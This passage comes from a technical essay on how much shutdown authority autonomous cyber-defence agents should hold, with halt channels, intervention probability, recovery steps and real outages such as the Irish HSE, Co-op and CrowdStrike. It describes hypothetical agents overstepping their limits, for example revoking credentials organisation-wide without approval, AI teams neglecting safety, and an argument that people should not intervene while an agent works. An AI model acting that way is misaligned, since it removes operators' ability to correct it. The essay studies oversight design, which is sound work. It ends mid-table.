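Colledanchise and Ögren give the same lemma with the example of a robot's battery. The robot heads for its charger when the battery falls to 20%. Its other tasks use less than 5 percentage points in any one tick, so at least 15% remains when the guard triggers. The robot is never more than 100 units from the charger, and travelling that far uses 10 points, so it always arrives with some charge left. The guarantee fails if the robot can go further than 100 units away or if a task can drain the battery faster.

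### Two thresholds

A guard with only one threshold can switch back and forth rapidly. If the robot stopped charging as soon as its battery rose above 20%, the battery would drop back to 20% almost at once and the robot would return to the charger. Colledanchise and Ögren solve this by making the robot charge to 100% before it leaves.

Sprague and Ögren build the same idea into their proof. The emergency controller takes over when the system leaves a large region and gives up control only after the system reaches a smaller region inside it. In the cart example, the controller takes over when the cart is too far from the centre and keeps control until the cart is almost at rest near the centre. A flag called ResettingPosition acts as a latch by recording that this reset is under way. The published pseudocode uses the comparison operator where it should assign a value to the flag, so code copied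 literally from it would never set the flag.

In the factory, a guard with one threshold might cut the link when the attacker is four steps from disrupting Op_Server and reopen it at five. The estimated distance could easily move between four and five on successive ticks. Each cut would interrupt the flow of orders and data, and each reopening would give the attacker another chance to cross.

A second threshold stops the switching, but the cart's automatic release is too risky on a network, where an attacker can stay quiet until every server looks clean. In the worked branch, the latch therefore stays set until an operator releases it, however good the readings are.

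### Can the guarantee survive an attacker?

The lemma does seem to apply to CAGE Challenge 2, at least at first. The attacker takes one action a turn, so it can get at most one step closer to disrupting Op_Server on each tick. If the guard triggers when the attacker is k steps away or fewer, the cut comes in time when:

k ≥ a × (m + 1)

Here a is the most steps the attacker can take in one tick, and m is the number of ticks between the evidence arriving and the cut taking effect. The extra 1 allows for an attacker who was just outside the threshold at the previous check. In the five-tick example, the evidence arrived on tick 1 and the link closed by tick 4, so m is 3. With a at 1, k must be at least 4, so the trigger at four steps is just early enough. A second failed command would have made it too late.

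If the attacker could take two steps per tick, k would have to be 8, and the guard would have to cut the link at about the time the attacker was taking its first enterprise server, before the ordinary defence had much chance to respond. More frequent ticks would help only a little, because halving the tick length halves a but doubles the number of ticks the firewall needs to close the link. Only the allowance for the previous check gets smaller.

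On a real network, nobody can set *a* with confidence. The robot's designer controls everything that drains its battery and can limit each task, but the defender controls only its own actions. A stolen administrator password for Op_Server could turn the attacker's last four steps into one. In the lemma's terms, the attacker could then jump straight from S into O, skipping the zone where the emergency controller works.

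The lemma also assumes that the guard checks the true state of the system, but the defender in the factory has only an unreliable summary of it. The quiet exploit that Potteiger and colleagues added to the game in October 2026 makes that summary less reliable. Suppose the attacker must exploit two enterprise servers to reach Op_Server, and the detections are independent. Although the attacker still takes one step at a time, the chance that monitoring misses both exploits rises from 0.25% with ordinary exploits to 81% with quiet ones, at the detection rates in that game.

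The same experiments show that a good record against known attackers proves little. B_line and Meander never disrupted Op_Server when CardiffUni's agent was defending it. The researchers then trained a new attacker against that agent without giving it any new actions, and the new attacker disrupted the server on 66% of steps. A newer defender called KEEP held out against an attacker trained in the same way under the original rules. Once the attacker had the quiet exploit, it disrupted the server on 71% of steps. Retraining KEEP cut this to 8% but slightly worsened its scores against B_line and Meander.

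None of these defenders had an emergency branch, so the results don't show how often one would fail. They do suggest that a designer should not estimate a or m from B_line and Meander alone, and should estimate them again whenever attackers gain new abilities.

The lemma also assumes that the emergency controller succeeds from anywhere in its zone. Nothing opposes the robot as it drives to its charger, but an attacker can keep working while a cyber-defence agent's emergency branch runs, and can attack the branch itself.

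Ögren and Sprague do give a bound that allows for outside interference. Suppose a task has N stages, and each move goes forward with probability p and otherwise undoes earlier progress. The expected number of moves to finish is then at most N / p^N. For three stages, the limit is about 4 moves if p is 0.9 and 24 if p is 0.5. This offers some reassurance when the interference is accidental, like the update at tick 5. If an attacker can undo every step, p is zero and there is no limit. The bound also guarantees only that the task will eventually finish, and the attacker might disrupt Op_Server before then.

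The guarantee is strongest once the link is closed. An attacker on the enterprise side then can't reach Op_Server over the network, however fast or quiet it is, provided that there is no other route and it can't reopen the link. The speed limit matters only until the link is closed. A designer who can't trust any estimate of a should therefore focus on making the link faster to close and harder to reopen, for example with a switch that takes commands only over a separate management network. Closing the link doesn't stop an attacker already in the operational subnet.

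## Who may order a shutdown, and how service resumes

In the worked example, the emergency branch cuts off the operational subnet without human approval, and the subnet stays cut off until an operator releases the latch. The agent needs that power beforehand, and someone must have the right to end the emergency. The candidates for holding these powers are the agent, the operator on duty and the service owner, who in the factory would be the production manager.

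### Speed against knowledge

The argument for letting the agent act without approval is that an attack may move faster than people can respond. In the five-tick example, the agent triggered the cut when the attacker was four steps from disrupting Op_Server, which was just early enough. For each tick it had to wait for approval, the agent would need to ask one step earlier. If the operator took ten ticks to answer, it would have to ask when the attacker was 14 steps away. B_line needs only about 15 turns for its whole attack, so the agent would be asking to cut off production almost as soon as any attack began.

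Published response times can omit this delay. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that investigates alerts and recommends containment measures to an analyst. The system's median time of 6.33 seconds is measured only until the recommendation appears on the screen, so it excludes the time the analyst needs to read the recommendation and decide. The abstract nevertheless presents this figure as a full cycle including human approval.

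The case against is that the agent may not know what a system is for. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) point out in *PocketAgents* that a bulk transfer may be data theft on one host and a scheduled backup on another. Someone who knows about the backup can recognise it in seconds, but an agent without that knowledge may be unable to tell from the traffic alone. Mistakes aren't rare either. When Vallabhaneni's team tested their system on recorded network traffic, about 9% of its positive verdicts were wrong.

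Pre-authorised limits partly address each argument. The owner decides in advance what the agent may do and to which machines, so the agent can act at once and still use the owner's knowledge. In PocketAgents, a file called a manifest lists the permitted actions, and separate software rejects any request not on the list. A second file records local facts such as trusted subnets and each host's role.

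Barbieri and colleagues tested this in 18 trials against an emulated ransomware attack. In 13, the agents contained the attack by blocking the attacker's connection. In four, the software rejected the language model's report because it was malformed, and in one the model decided not to act. Strict limits can therefore stop a needed defence because of a formatting error. The researchers did not measure how often the agents would block harmless traffic. The manifest restricts only the type of action, so an agent that may block connections can still block the backup server.

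### An operating envelope for the agent

SecODD, the framework from Kang and colleagues, sets such limits in more detail. It adapts an idea from driverless cars, which have permission to drive themselves only under stated conditions. For a cyber-defence agent, the envelope is a set of permitted combinations of asset, time, data and response. The example for a company's security team looks roughly like this:

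| | Inside the envelope | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Non-production machines, sandboxed accounts | Production administrator roles, customer-facing services |
| Time | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, deployments, change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal or low-sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Responses | Observe, alert, throttle, isolate a host | Revoke credentials across the whole organisation |

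An action must pass on every row. For example, an agent may isolate a test machine on a quiet afternoon but not halfway through a migration. Under these limits the factory's agent could never cut off the operational subnet, so the production manager would have to add an exception for this, tied to the trigger, which the framework allows.

The agent is always in one of four control states:

- In Advisory, it proposes actions and a person approves them.
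- In Reversible Automated, it acts alone, provided that someone can undo the action within a fixed time. The example is quarantining a host in a way that staff can reverse within minutes.
- In High-Impact Automated, it takes more serious actions that the organisation has authorised in advance, and people must review them afterwards. Actions that affect accounts or customer-facing systems also need two people's approval.
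- In Halt, the agent stops and keeps only the minimum of authority.

"Reversible" is hard to apply consistently. Kang's team count quarantining a host as reversible, while Vallabhaneni and colleagues put disconnecting a host among the irreversible measures that always need a person's approval. Both views are defensible, because reconnecting a cable takes a moment but a batch of chemicals that spoiled in the meantime cannot be recovered. The owner should therefore classify each action by its effect on the service rather than by the command, which puts isolating User3 and isolating Op_Server in different classes.

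### The chance that someone can intervene

SecODD also includes a number for human oversight, the intervention probability. It is the probability that a qualified person can override the agent within a set time limit, given the control state and the moment:

P_int = Pr(qualified override within the limit | control state, time)

An organisation would estimate it from records of how quickly staff acknowledged past alerts, whether the override channels were working, and who was on call. This is better than declaring that a human is in the loop, because the estimate would be close to zero for a dashboard nobody is watching at 3 a.m.

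Kang's team use the number for auditing, but it also helps decide how long an agent should wait for approval. In the earlier example, there is a 30% chance that the threat is unmitigable, and cutting the link at once loses 115 points on average. Suppose instead that the agent asks the operator first, that any operator who answers knows whether the threat is unmitigable, and that the agent cuts the link anyway if nobody answers.

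| Wait | Average loss if the operator answers | Average loss if nobody does | Chance of an answer that makes waiting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 48 | 118 | Above 4% |
| 10 turns | 72 | 142 | Above 39% |

A short wait is worthwhile even if the operator will probably miss the message, but a long one is worthwhile only if the operator is fairly reliable. The value of waiting also depends on what the agent does when nobody answers. If it did nothing, its average loss in that case would be 150, and even a one-turn wait would need a 34% chance of an answer to be worthwhile.

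The calculation has the awkward consequence that the agent should wait least when the fewest people are watching. Under SecODD, though, a low intervention probability counts against the organisation afterwards. The best solution is to put more people on call. Failing that, the owner could limit the agent at night to measures that do little damage if they prove wrong.

An attacker may also prevent the operator from responding, by flooding them with alerts or cutting the connection to the pager. If the default is to do nothing, this disables the emergency branch, and if it is to shut everything down, the attacker can stop the factory. The default should be a limited measure that the owner has already accepted, such as island mode with Op_Server still running.

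### Rehearsed rollback and two ways to halt

Kang's team require a rehearsed rollback for every reversible action and a documented fallback for every high-impact one. Each procedure must list the conditions that should hold before and after it runs, which systems depend on one another, the order of recovery and how to verify the result. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act alone until a new test succeeds. This rule is sensible because a rollback that has never been tested may not work.

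A qualified operator must also be able to halt the agent through at least two independent channels. Halting must reduce the agent's authority without giving attackers new ways in, a known danger with spacecraft safe modes. In the factory, one channel might be a command on the operator's console and the other a separate management connection that disables the agent's account. The channels would not be independent if both needed the company's ordinary login service.

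Halting the agent should start the scripted defence at the same time. SENTINEL-RL's kill switch returns the system to basic rule-based logging within a minute. Logging does not remove intruders, so the network would then depend on how quickly its staff could remove them, much like the network with the sleeping defender.

### Two failures on paper

Kang's team apply the framework to two hypothetical failures. Each gets four pass-or-fail checks: whether the action was inside the envelope, whether at least 95% of the required evidence survives, whether people could override in time, and whether recovery worked or had a rehearsed fallback. The passes and failures follow from each scenario's assumptions, and nobody measured them in a working security team.

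In the earlier case of the migration mistaken for ransomware, the evidence is complete, people could have overridden the agent in time, and the rollback worked, according to the audit. The only failure is that the declared envelope omitted the migration. A customer-facing service still went down, so a good chance of human intervention limits how long a mistake lasts but does not prevent the mistake.

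The remedies include requiring two independent signs of ransomware and suspending the agent's authority if the mistake keeps happening on the same class of asset.

The scenario mistakenly places the agent in Reversible Automated, even though the agent freezes the service account of a critical server, which is the paper's own example of a high-impact action. Under the framework's rules, the freeze should have waited for two approvals, and one of the approvers might have known about the migration. A response that combines several actions should take the class of the most serious one.

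Many login systems ask for a one-time code that the user's device and the server each calculate from the current time. In the other scenario, the two clocks drift apart during maintenance, so valid codes start to fail. The agent mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes credentials across the whole organisation, which locks out legitimate users.

This time the action is outside the envelope, and the human check also fails because the agent alerted people only after it had acted. The framework removes organisation-wide revocation from the agent's default powers. Serious actions on accounts would need approval from both the security supervisor and the owner of the login system. If there is a clock fault or a maintenance flag, the agent must drop to Advisory or Halt. Milder measures can then take over, such as limiting the rate of login attempts or asking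 for extra proof of identity.

The lockout could also block the operators who need to stop the agent. Their emergency accounts should therefore be kept outside the system where the agent can revoke access, and should not depend on that system's clock.

After an incident, SecODD combines the findings into a score for how far the organisation running the agent is accountable:

L = α × (1 if outside the envelope) + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × (1 if a due-care condition failed)

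The seven due-care conditions include tamper-evident logs, independent testing and practised overrides. The migration case adds to the score mainly through α, and the lockout through both α and β. The paper leaves the weights to each sector, so the formula is more useful as a checklist for investigators than as a measurement, and it gives no legal immunity.

### Dividing authority in the factory

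Reversibility, reach and the time available all support a split like the one below. This version illustrates the split for the running example and is based on the safe states chosen earlier.

| Measure | Who may order it | If nobody answers in time | Who may end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one user machine | Agent | No approval needed | Agent, after a verified restore |
| Cut the user subnet off from the servers | Agent, which alerts the operator | No approval needed | Operator |
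| Cut off the operational subnet | Operator, or the agent when the trigger is active | Agent makes the cut | Operator, with the owner's agreement |
| Stop the service on Op_Server | Owner, with the process engineers | Nothing happens | Owner |
| Halt the agent | Operator or owner | A separate machine halts it if its code fails a signature check | Operator, after a review |

The effects of an action matter more than its technical difficulty in deciding whether the agent may take it. Stopping the service on Op_Server takes one command, but it stops production and could be dangerous in the middle of a process, so the agent may never do it. Cutting off the operational subnet is a harder case, but the agent may do it because the subnet can run alone for some hours, which gives people time to correct a mistake. If the engineers found that it could run alone for only ten minutes, the owner should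 withdraw this permission.

Ending a measure requires at least as much authority as ordering it, because a mistaken reconnection may give the attacker control of Op_Server, which is worse than losing some hours of orders and data to a mistaken disconnection.

### Several agents

A larger network may have a separate agent for each subnet, in which case it must be clear which agents are allowed to order a shutdown. Giving all of them this authority can result in none of them using it, even though it sounds like the safest option.

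*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal and a cost goal that could not both be met. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and small with the remaining two.

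Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system, and when they noticed harm, they more often ignored it or left it to someone else. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference on the sepsis task, but less on a second task, building a news recommender.

Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task, and neither did telling agents to escalate concerns to the manager. The most reliable fix was naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system, and having the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. Naming a lead without writing down the requirements worked on three of the five models but unevenly on the other two.

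The experiments used only Claude models on office and programming tasks, with no attacker present, so they are indirect evidence about cyber defence. They are still a reason to avoid a rule that "any agent may shut down the network if necessary". A better rule would let each agent isolate hosts in its own subnet and raise an alarm, and would name one agent that must judge those alarms and may cut the links between subnets. A written document should define what counts as an emergency.

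A single lead is also an obvious target. An attacker could disable it to prevent a shutdown or hijack it to cause one. The lead therefore needs a named deputy that takes over when it stops responding, and the lead should have to satisfy the same explicit trigger as a lone agent before ordering a shutdown. Requiring several agents to vote would protect against one hijacked agent, but it takes time and spreads responsibility again. Srinivasan's team did not test voting.

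### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The requirement applies to the AI system, so for a cyber-defence agent it means halting the agent, not shutting down the network.

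The requirement doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as running critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk as products or parts of products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

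Most cybersecurity tools will probably not be classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act. An AI system used in critical infrastructure is high-risk if it is a safety component, but the Act says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). In the electricity grid examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, a monitor that only alerts security staff and works independently of the operational technology is not high-risk, but a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about shutdown procedures is high-risk.

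An agent that can itself cut off OT falls between these examples because its purpose is cybersecurity but it does more than send alerts. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an amended definition under which a component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. A supplier would therefore be unwise to rely on the cybersecurity exemption if a false shutdown could injure someone. The Commission's examples come from guidelines that were still a draft when consultation on them closed in July 2026.

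The Act's critical infrastructure category covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not cover manufacturing, but an agent in the factory could still be high-risk as a safety component of machinery. The July regulation removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

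Outside the EU, the main official document is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, non-binding guidance that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published on 3 December 2025 with partners from six other countries. The risks CISA names include models of the physical process that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety procedures. Both are relevant to an agent's authority to order a shutdown. If the plant has changed since the engineers wrote the list of safe states, the agent may choose one that is no longer safe, so the owner's permission should expire unless the engineers renew it.

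### Returning to service

No standard procedure exists for returning a cyber-defence agent to service after an emergency. The recovery sequence below is based on design reasoning for the case where the attacker held Ent2 and the agent cut off the operational subnet.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Restoring Ent2 erases its memory, so staff or the scripted defence should copy that first if the attack allows. The agent's inputs, commands and software versions also need to be in storage that it cannot rewrite. SecODD recommends a one-way connection for this, through which data can leave but no commands can return.
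2. **Confirm that the attacker is gone.** Quiet readings are weak evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that the attacker remains and each check has a 10% chance of noticing, as monitoring does with the quiet exploit in the extended CAGE game. After ten clean checks the chance is still 26%, and it takes 28 to bring it below 5%. An attacker who does nothing will pass any number of them. It is safer to isolate User0, restore every other host the attacker could have reached from trusted copies, and replace all the passwords and keys stored on them.
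3. **Restore dependencies in order.** Clocks and login services come before the servers that rely on them, or the lockout from the clock scenario could happen during the recovery. The process engineers then compare Op_Server's records with the physical equipment. The link stays closed throughout.
4. **Release the latch.** The operator does this with the production manager's agreement, using an account that the agent cannot use, and only then reopens the link. In the opposite order, the emergency branch would find the link open on its next tick and close it again.
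5. **Widen the agent's authority in stages.** The learned policy gets new credentials, not its old ones. It starts in Advisory, where staff compare its proposals with what they would have done, then regains the user machines, and later the servers. The scripted defence has to keep running until the policy can act again, or the network would have no working defence just after an attack.

The last two steps are separate because releasing the latch depends on whether the network is safe to reconnect, while widening the agent's authority depends on whether the agent is fit to defend it. If the agent behaved well and only the attack was unusual, the final step might take a day. If the shutdown was false, the agent should stay in Advisory until someone has found and fixed the cause.

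Releasing the latch automatically after a period of clean readings is risky, because the shutdown itself can make the readings clean. While the link is closed, the attacker can't approach Op_Server, so the trigger stops firing even if the attacker still holds Ent2. When the agent reopens the link, the attacker resumes, and the agent closes it again. If each outage lasts ten turns and the attacker needs five to set off the trigger, the link is down two-thirds of the time. An attacker who only wants to disrupt production can therefore do so without reaching Op_Server.

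This can happen without an attacker. Suppose an agent blocks all logins because of the clock fault and lifts the block when the failures stop. The failures stop because nobody can log in, but the clock is still wrong. When users try to log in again, the failures resume and the agent blocks all logins again.

Automatic release is reasonable for measures that cause little disruption, such as isolating one office machine, provided that the agent may do it only once or twice before a person has to review it. A person should always decide whether to release the operational subnet. If the operator hasn't started the review within a set time, the alert should go to the production manager, because a false shutdown could otherwise last all weekend.

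## How automated shutdown harms operational networks

A false shutdown that lasts all weekend is one of several ways a cyber-defence agent can damage the network it guards. Ligo, Kott and Linkov made the general argument in a 2021 article, *Autonomous Cyberdefense Introduces Risk*, and Kott repeated it two years later. To fight malware, an agent needs the power to delete programs, stop processes and close connections, and Kott likens it to "a robot that, by necessity, must be given a chain saw". However carefully its developers work, they can't guarantee that it will never disable the computer it is defending.

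Kott argues that owners should weigh the damage the agent might do against the losses if it does nothing, and that people should not intervene while it is working. He compares intervening to a passenger grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car when a pedestrian appears. The passenger is out of practice, and a human defender is even worse placed because network events are too fast and too numerous to follow. Kott says people should instead shape the agent beforehand, through its goals, training examples, rules and tests.

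That advice suits decisions that take seconds. A shutdown lasts hours or weeks, long enough for people to notice a mistake, so the advice is a poor reason to take away the operator's power to end it. Kott also confines destructive actions to the computer the agent runs on. The agent in CAGE Challenge 2 acts on 13 hosts, and the emergency branch in the worked example would cut off four of them at once, so a mistake would affect far more of the network.

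We have little direct evidence of how much harm such mistakes do, because learned defenders have rarely been used outside the laboratory. The outages below had other causes. People ordered most of them, a safety system triggered one, and attackers or a faulty update caused the rest. They show the harm that stopping a working network can do, but not how often an agent would stop one wrongly. The closest recent hint comes from Vallabhaneni and colleagues, who found that about 9% of their system's positive verdicts were wrong.

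### Shutting down for no reason

On 7 March 2008, an engineer installed a software update on one computer at the Hatch nuclear power plant in Georgia, and Unit 2 went into an emergency shutdown for 48 hours. Krebs (2008) reported in the *Washington Post* that the computer was on the plant's business network and monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the main control systems. The update synchronised the data on the two systems. According to an explanation quoted by Garabito in *Software Update Shuts Down Nuclear Power Plant*, the computer reset the data on the control system when it restarted, and the safety systems interpreted the missing data as a drop in the plant's cooling water.

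The plant was not under attack when its safety system shut it down automatically. The shutdown was arguably right, since nobody should run a reactor without knowing how much cooling water there is. The mistake was to let a business computer overwrite data that the safety system relied on.

A cyber-defence agent could make a similar mistake about a host that stops reporting. Missing data can also mislead it in the other direction. In the five-tick example, the trigger stopped firing when Ent2 stopped reporting, and only the latch kept the emergency branch running. The agent should record a missing reading as unknown and look for the same information elsewhere, although this delays its response when an attacker has silenced the host.

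A one-way link out of the control system would probably have prevented the Hatch shutdown. With such a link, though, engineers have to carry updates and settings across by hand, which is slow and can introduce errors.

### Services that depend on the one that stops

The Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services, had over 70,000 devices at about 4,000 locations when ransomware hit it on 14 May 2021. Its staff switched off all its IT systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review for the HSE's board, found that this removed the attacker's access. The shutdown also cut off clinicians' access to patient records and laboratory systems, and took down payroll, email and networked phones. Staff went back to paper, fax and mobile phones.

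The shutdown harmed some hospitals that the attacker had barely touched. According to the Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), it affected all the HSE's systems, encrypted or not. Several independently run hospitals still had working systems of their own, but the HSE had withdrawn their access to the national ones, and this was their main problem. For example, staff could take new X-rays but couldn't look up old ones or send images to another hospital.

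Radiotherapy stopped at five centres, and the HSE had to plan urgent treatment in private hospitals. The audit doesn't separate the effects of the ransomware from those of the shutdown. That may be impossible for a system that was both encrypted and switched off.

The British retailer Co-op discovered a less obvious kind of dependency when its staff cut off part of its network during an attack in 2025. Its executives described the effects to MPs in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *UK economic security* (2025). Employees of Co-op's legal services business all logged in through routes that the security team had locked down, so the business stopped taking new clients and concentrated on its most urgent cases. Independent co-operative societies that buy their stock through Co-op also had supply problems, although nobody had attacked them. Co-op had to decide which shops to supply first,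 because some Scottish islands have no other shop.

Jaguar Land Rover is the largest British example. It shut down its own systems after an attack at the end of August 2025, and its factories stood idle for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates cyber incidents, put the cost to the country's economy at £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations. Most of these were suppliers or dealers with no say in the decision to shut down. Computer Weekly's *One year on from the M&S cyber attack* (2026) reported that the repercussions were still spreading nearly eight months later.

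Operators can limit this harm by dividing the network into segments that can run alone, and by listing what each segment needs from the others before giving an agent the power to separate them. This worked for Co-op, whose online business, shops and payment systems were on separate segments and kept running. But division makes it harder for staff to reach the applications they need, and PwC found that the Irish health network was undivided for this reason.

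Old systems also make networks hard to divide. Archie Norman, the chairman of Marks and Spencer (M&S), told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that a retailer can't have completely watertight compartments, because only a new business could design its systems that way and other businesses inherit theirs. His colleague Victoria McKenzie-Gould said that many systems have to exchange data before a customer can buy anything. The Comptroller and Auditor General reported an initial estimate of almost €657 million over seven years for security improvements in general at the HSE.

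The equivalent in the factory is the assumption that the operational subnet can run alone for some hours. If Op_Server turned out to check its software licence on an enterprise server every 30 minutes, the agent's supposedly mild measure would stop production.

### Losing sight and control of equipment

Operators usually monitor physical equipment over a network. If an agent cuts that network, temperatures and pressures keep changing, but operators no longer receive readings and may be unable to send commands. Equipment with local controls can keep running, but equipment that relies on instructions from elsewhere may stop or keep repeating the last instruction it received.

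Automated shutdown could disrupt supermarket refrigeration. Hadfield (2026), in *Coop Italia store fridges hit in latest cyber attacks*, noted that many retailers control their fridges online for efficiency, which leaves them open to hackers. Bicknell (2026), in *Why European supermarket cyberattacks mark OT watershed*, argued that the attacks on European supermarkets make operational technology a risk for company boards to deal with. Attackers caused the trouble in these cases, but an agent that cut the fridges' online connection to keep attackers out would also cut off the staff who watch the temperatures.

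In May 2021, ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline's business computers, and staff shut down the main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast as a precaution. It stayed shut for about five days, and drivers in several states queued for petrol. The attackers had not taken over the pipeline's controls, but the company could not be sure of the computers around the pipeline. An agent that can't tell how far an attacker has got would face the same choice about whether to stop a physical process.

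Manual control is the usual countermeasure. A year after the attack on Colonial Pipeline, the US pipeline regulator, PHMSA, began a penalty action against the company, holding that the lack of a suitable communication plan had made the fuel shortage worse. In *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, the law firm Vinson & Elkins questioned whether forcing a company into manual operation makes anyone safer when the company would rather assess the situation first. The firm works for the energy industry, so it has an interest in this view, but the objection is reasonable because people who rarely run a pipeline by hand may run it badly.

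The factory's safe states rely on staff being able to take manual control before anyone isolates Op_Server. Staff need practice to do this reliably, but each drill takes time away from production or puts an inexperienced person in charge of live equipment. It would be sensible to hold the drills when the plant is already running slowly.

### Losing the evidence

Restoring or powering down a machine erases its memory, which may hold the only traces of how the attacker got in. CISA's guidance on ransomware therefore advises organisations to power machines down only if they cannot disconnect them. An agent that reinstalls everything within seconds could stop an attack but destroy the evidence needed to explain it. The attacker might then return by the same route, and the owner could not tell whether the automated trigger had stopped a real attack or responded to a false alarm.

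Co-op responded in a better order. Its staff first blocked communication in the affected zone, then looked for the source and found that the attack had reached several of the main controllers. They kept the block in place while they rebuilt about 40 key systems. Wiping the first suspicious machine and reconnecting might have left the attacker in control of the others. The company also had forensic investigators on contract before the attack, which cost money even in years without an attack.

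Isolation doesn't stop malware that is already running, so an agent that finds ransomware halfway through encrypting a disk may have to choose between preserving evidence and saving the remaining files. The owner should make that choice in advance for each class of machine. The files probably matter more on Op_Server, while the evidence matters more on a user machine with a recent backup.

A shutdown also prevents people from making new electronic records. In Ireland, hospital staff wrote on paper for weeks without the prompts that normally remind them to fill in each field, so some information may never have been recorded. Typing up the paper records took considerable effort once the systems were back. The HSE told the auditor that some data was irretrievable and that this would affect clinical practice for some time.

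### Getting started again

Turning systems off takes minutes, but Norman told MPs that bringing them back in a safe form was very difficult. M&S allowed no remote working at first, so everyone involved in the recovery had to be inside a protected data centre. This was slower than using contractors around the world, but the company feared a second attack.

The HSE took 130 days, until 21 September, to recover all its servers and 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. A month after the attack, it had decrypted about 47% of its servers and restored about 51% of its applications. The Comptroller and Auditor General compared the 130 days with an average of 70 days to contain a data breach among 550 organisations, though probably few of those were national health services.

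There were several reasons for the delay:

- The HSE had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, so its teams could not concentrate on the most important ones.
- Staff had to load the decryption software onto each device separately.
- Outside investigators had to check each hospital with signs of the attacker before it could reconnect. Hospitals then came back in stages, first without the internet, then with limited access, and finally as normal.

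The attackers posted a link to the decryption key on 20 May, although the HSE had refused to pay. PwC thought recovering from backups instead would very likely have taken considerably longer. The HSE spent €51 million on recovery and better security in 2021. That figure excludes much of the staff time and the independent hospitals' costs.

Encryption caused part of that delay. No ransomware ran at Co-op, so its outage is a cleaner measure of the effect of a shutdown alone. Co-op's staff kept the block in place for about a week, and service returned about 14 days after they imposed it, so roughly half the interruption came after they had lifted it. If restarting doubled the factory's outage in the same way, from 10 turns to 20, the break-even probability for a shutdown would double from 0.22 to 0.44.

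Spare capacity would shorten the outage. Norman said banks keep backups of their backups, with perhaps three times the cloud capacity they need, but that a retailer can't afford this. M&S's general counsel, Nick Folland, recommended being able to run the business with pen and paper. PwC found that the parts of the Irish health service that still used paper records were arguably the best equipped to cope.

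Nobody wants a hospital to use paper all year just to be ready for an attack. Co-op had paper procedures for its depots, which worked but were much less efficient than the computers. Its general counsel, Dominic Kendal-Ward, said the important question was how often a company tests such procedures.

### The same fault in many agents

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could not start properly, so people had to repair them one by one. Although no agent had decided to shut anything down, the outage shows how quickly a single mistake in security software can reach every machine that runs it.

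A company that puts the same defence agent at every site risks losing all its sites at once. Suppose it has 50 sites, and each agent wrongly cuts off its site once in 1,000 days on average. If the errors are independent, one site goes down about every 20 days, and two go down on the same day about once in 2.3 years. If the agents share a flaw, such as a trigger that misreads a particular software update, all 50 sites may go down together once in 1,000 days.

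The average number of lost site-days is the same in both cases, but the shared failure does more harm. A company with enough spare capacity to cover five sites would hardly notice the independent failures, but the shared failure would leave 45 sites without cover at the same time. Its backup site would probably go down too if it ran the same agent, and the recovery staff would have 50 sites to visit.

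Updating a few sites at a time limits the damage, because staff can detect a bad update before it reaches the rest. The last sites go without the latest protection for a while, which matters if the update fixes a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting. Running a different defence agent at the backup site also helps, but two products cost more to maintain, and staff will know each less well.

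Neither measure helps much if the flaw lies dormant in every agent until an outside event, such as a clock change, triggers it. In that case, the company needs a separate control that counts the sites that have disconnected themselves and blocks further automatic disconnections above a limit.

### Did disconnecting early help?

The case for an emergency shutdown is that it may still do less harm than the attack. The attacks on Co-op and M&S offer a rare chance to check this. Attackers got into both companies in April 2025, about a week apart, by impersonating an employee. Co-operative News' *UK retail co-ops face up to the rising cyber-crime threat* (2026) attributes the attacks to the same two loosely affiliated groups, Scattered Spider and DragonForce.

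At Co-op, the attackers got an account reset on 25 April and began misusing it about an hour later. Software restricted the account and alerted staff within minutes. Staff spent the next day locking accounts, and by the Sunday they had restricted remote access.

The following Thursday, software inside the network began trying to reach the attackers' website, probably to fetch the ransomware. Co-op's defences blocked known malicious addresses, but staff were watching 4,000 website contacts a minute and could not be sure of catching every malicious one, so they cut off all communication within the zone. By then, the attackers had copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth.

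Attackers entered M&S's systems on 17 April, and staff discovered the intrusion late in the afternoon of 19 April, the Saturday of the Easter weekend. The crisis team first met at 10 that night. M&S also closed systems to defend itself, and its executives said that more than half of its systems were unaffected even at the height of the attack. But a security adviser quoted by Computer Weekly said that the ransomware did run at M&S.

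| | Co-op | M&S |
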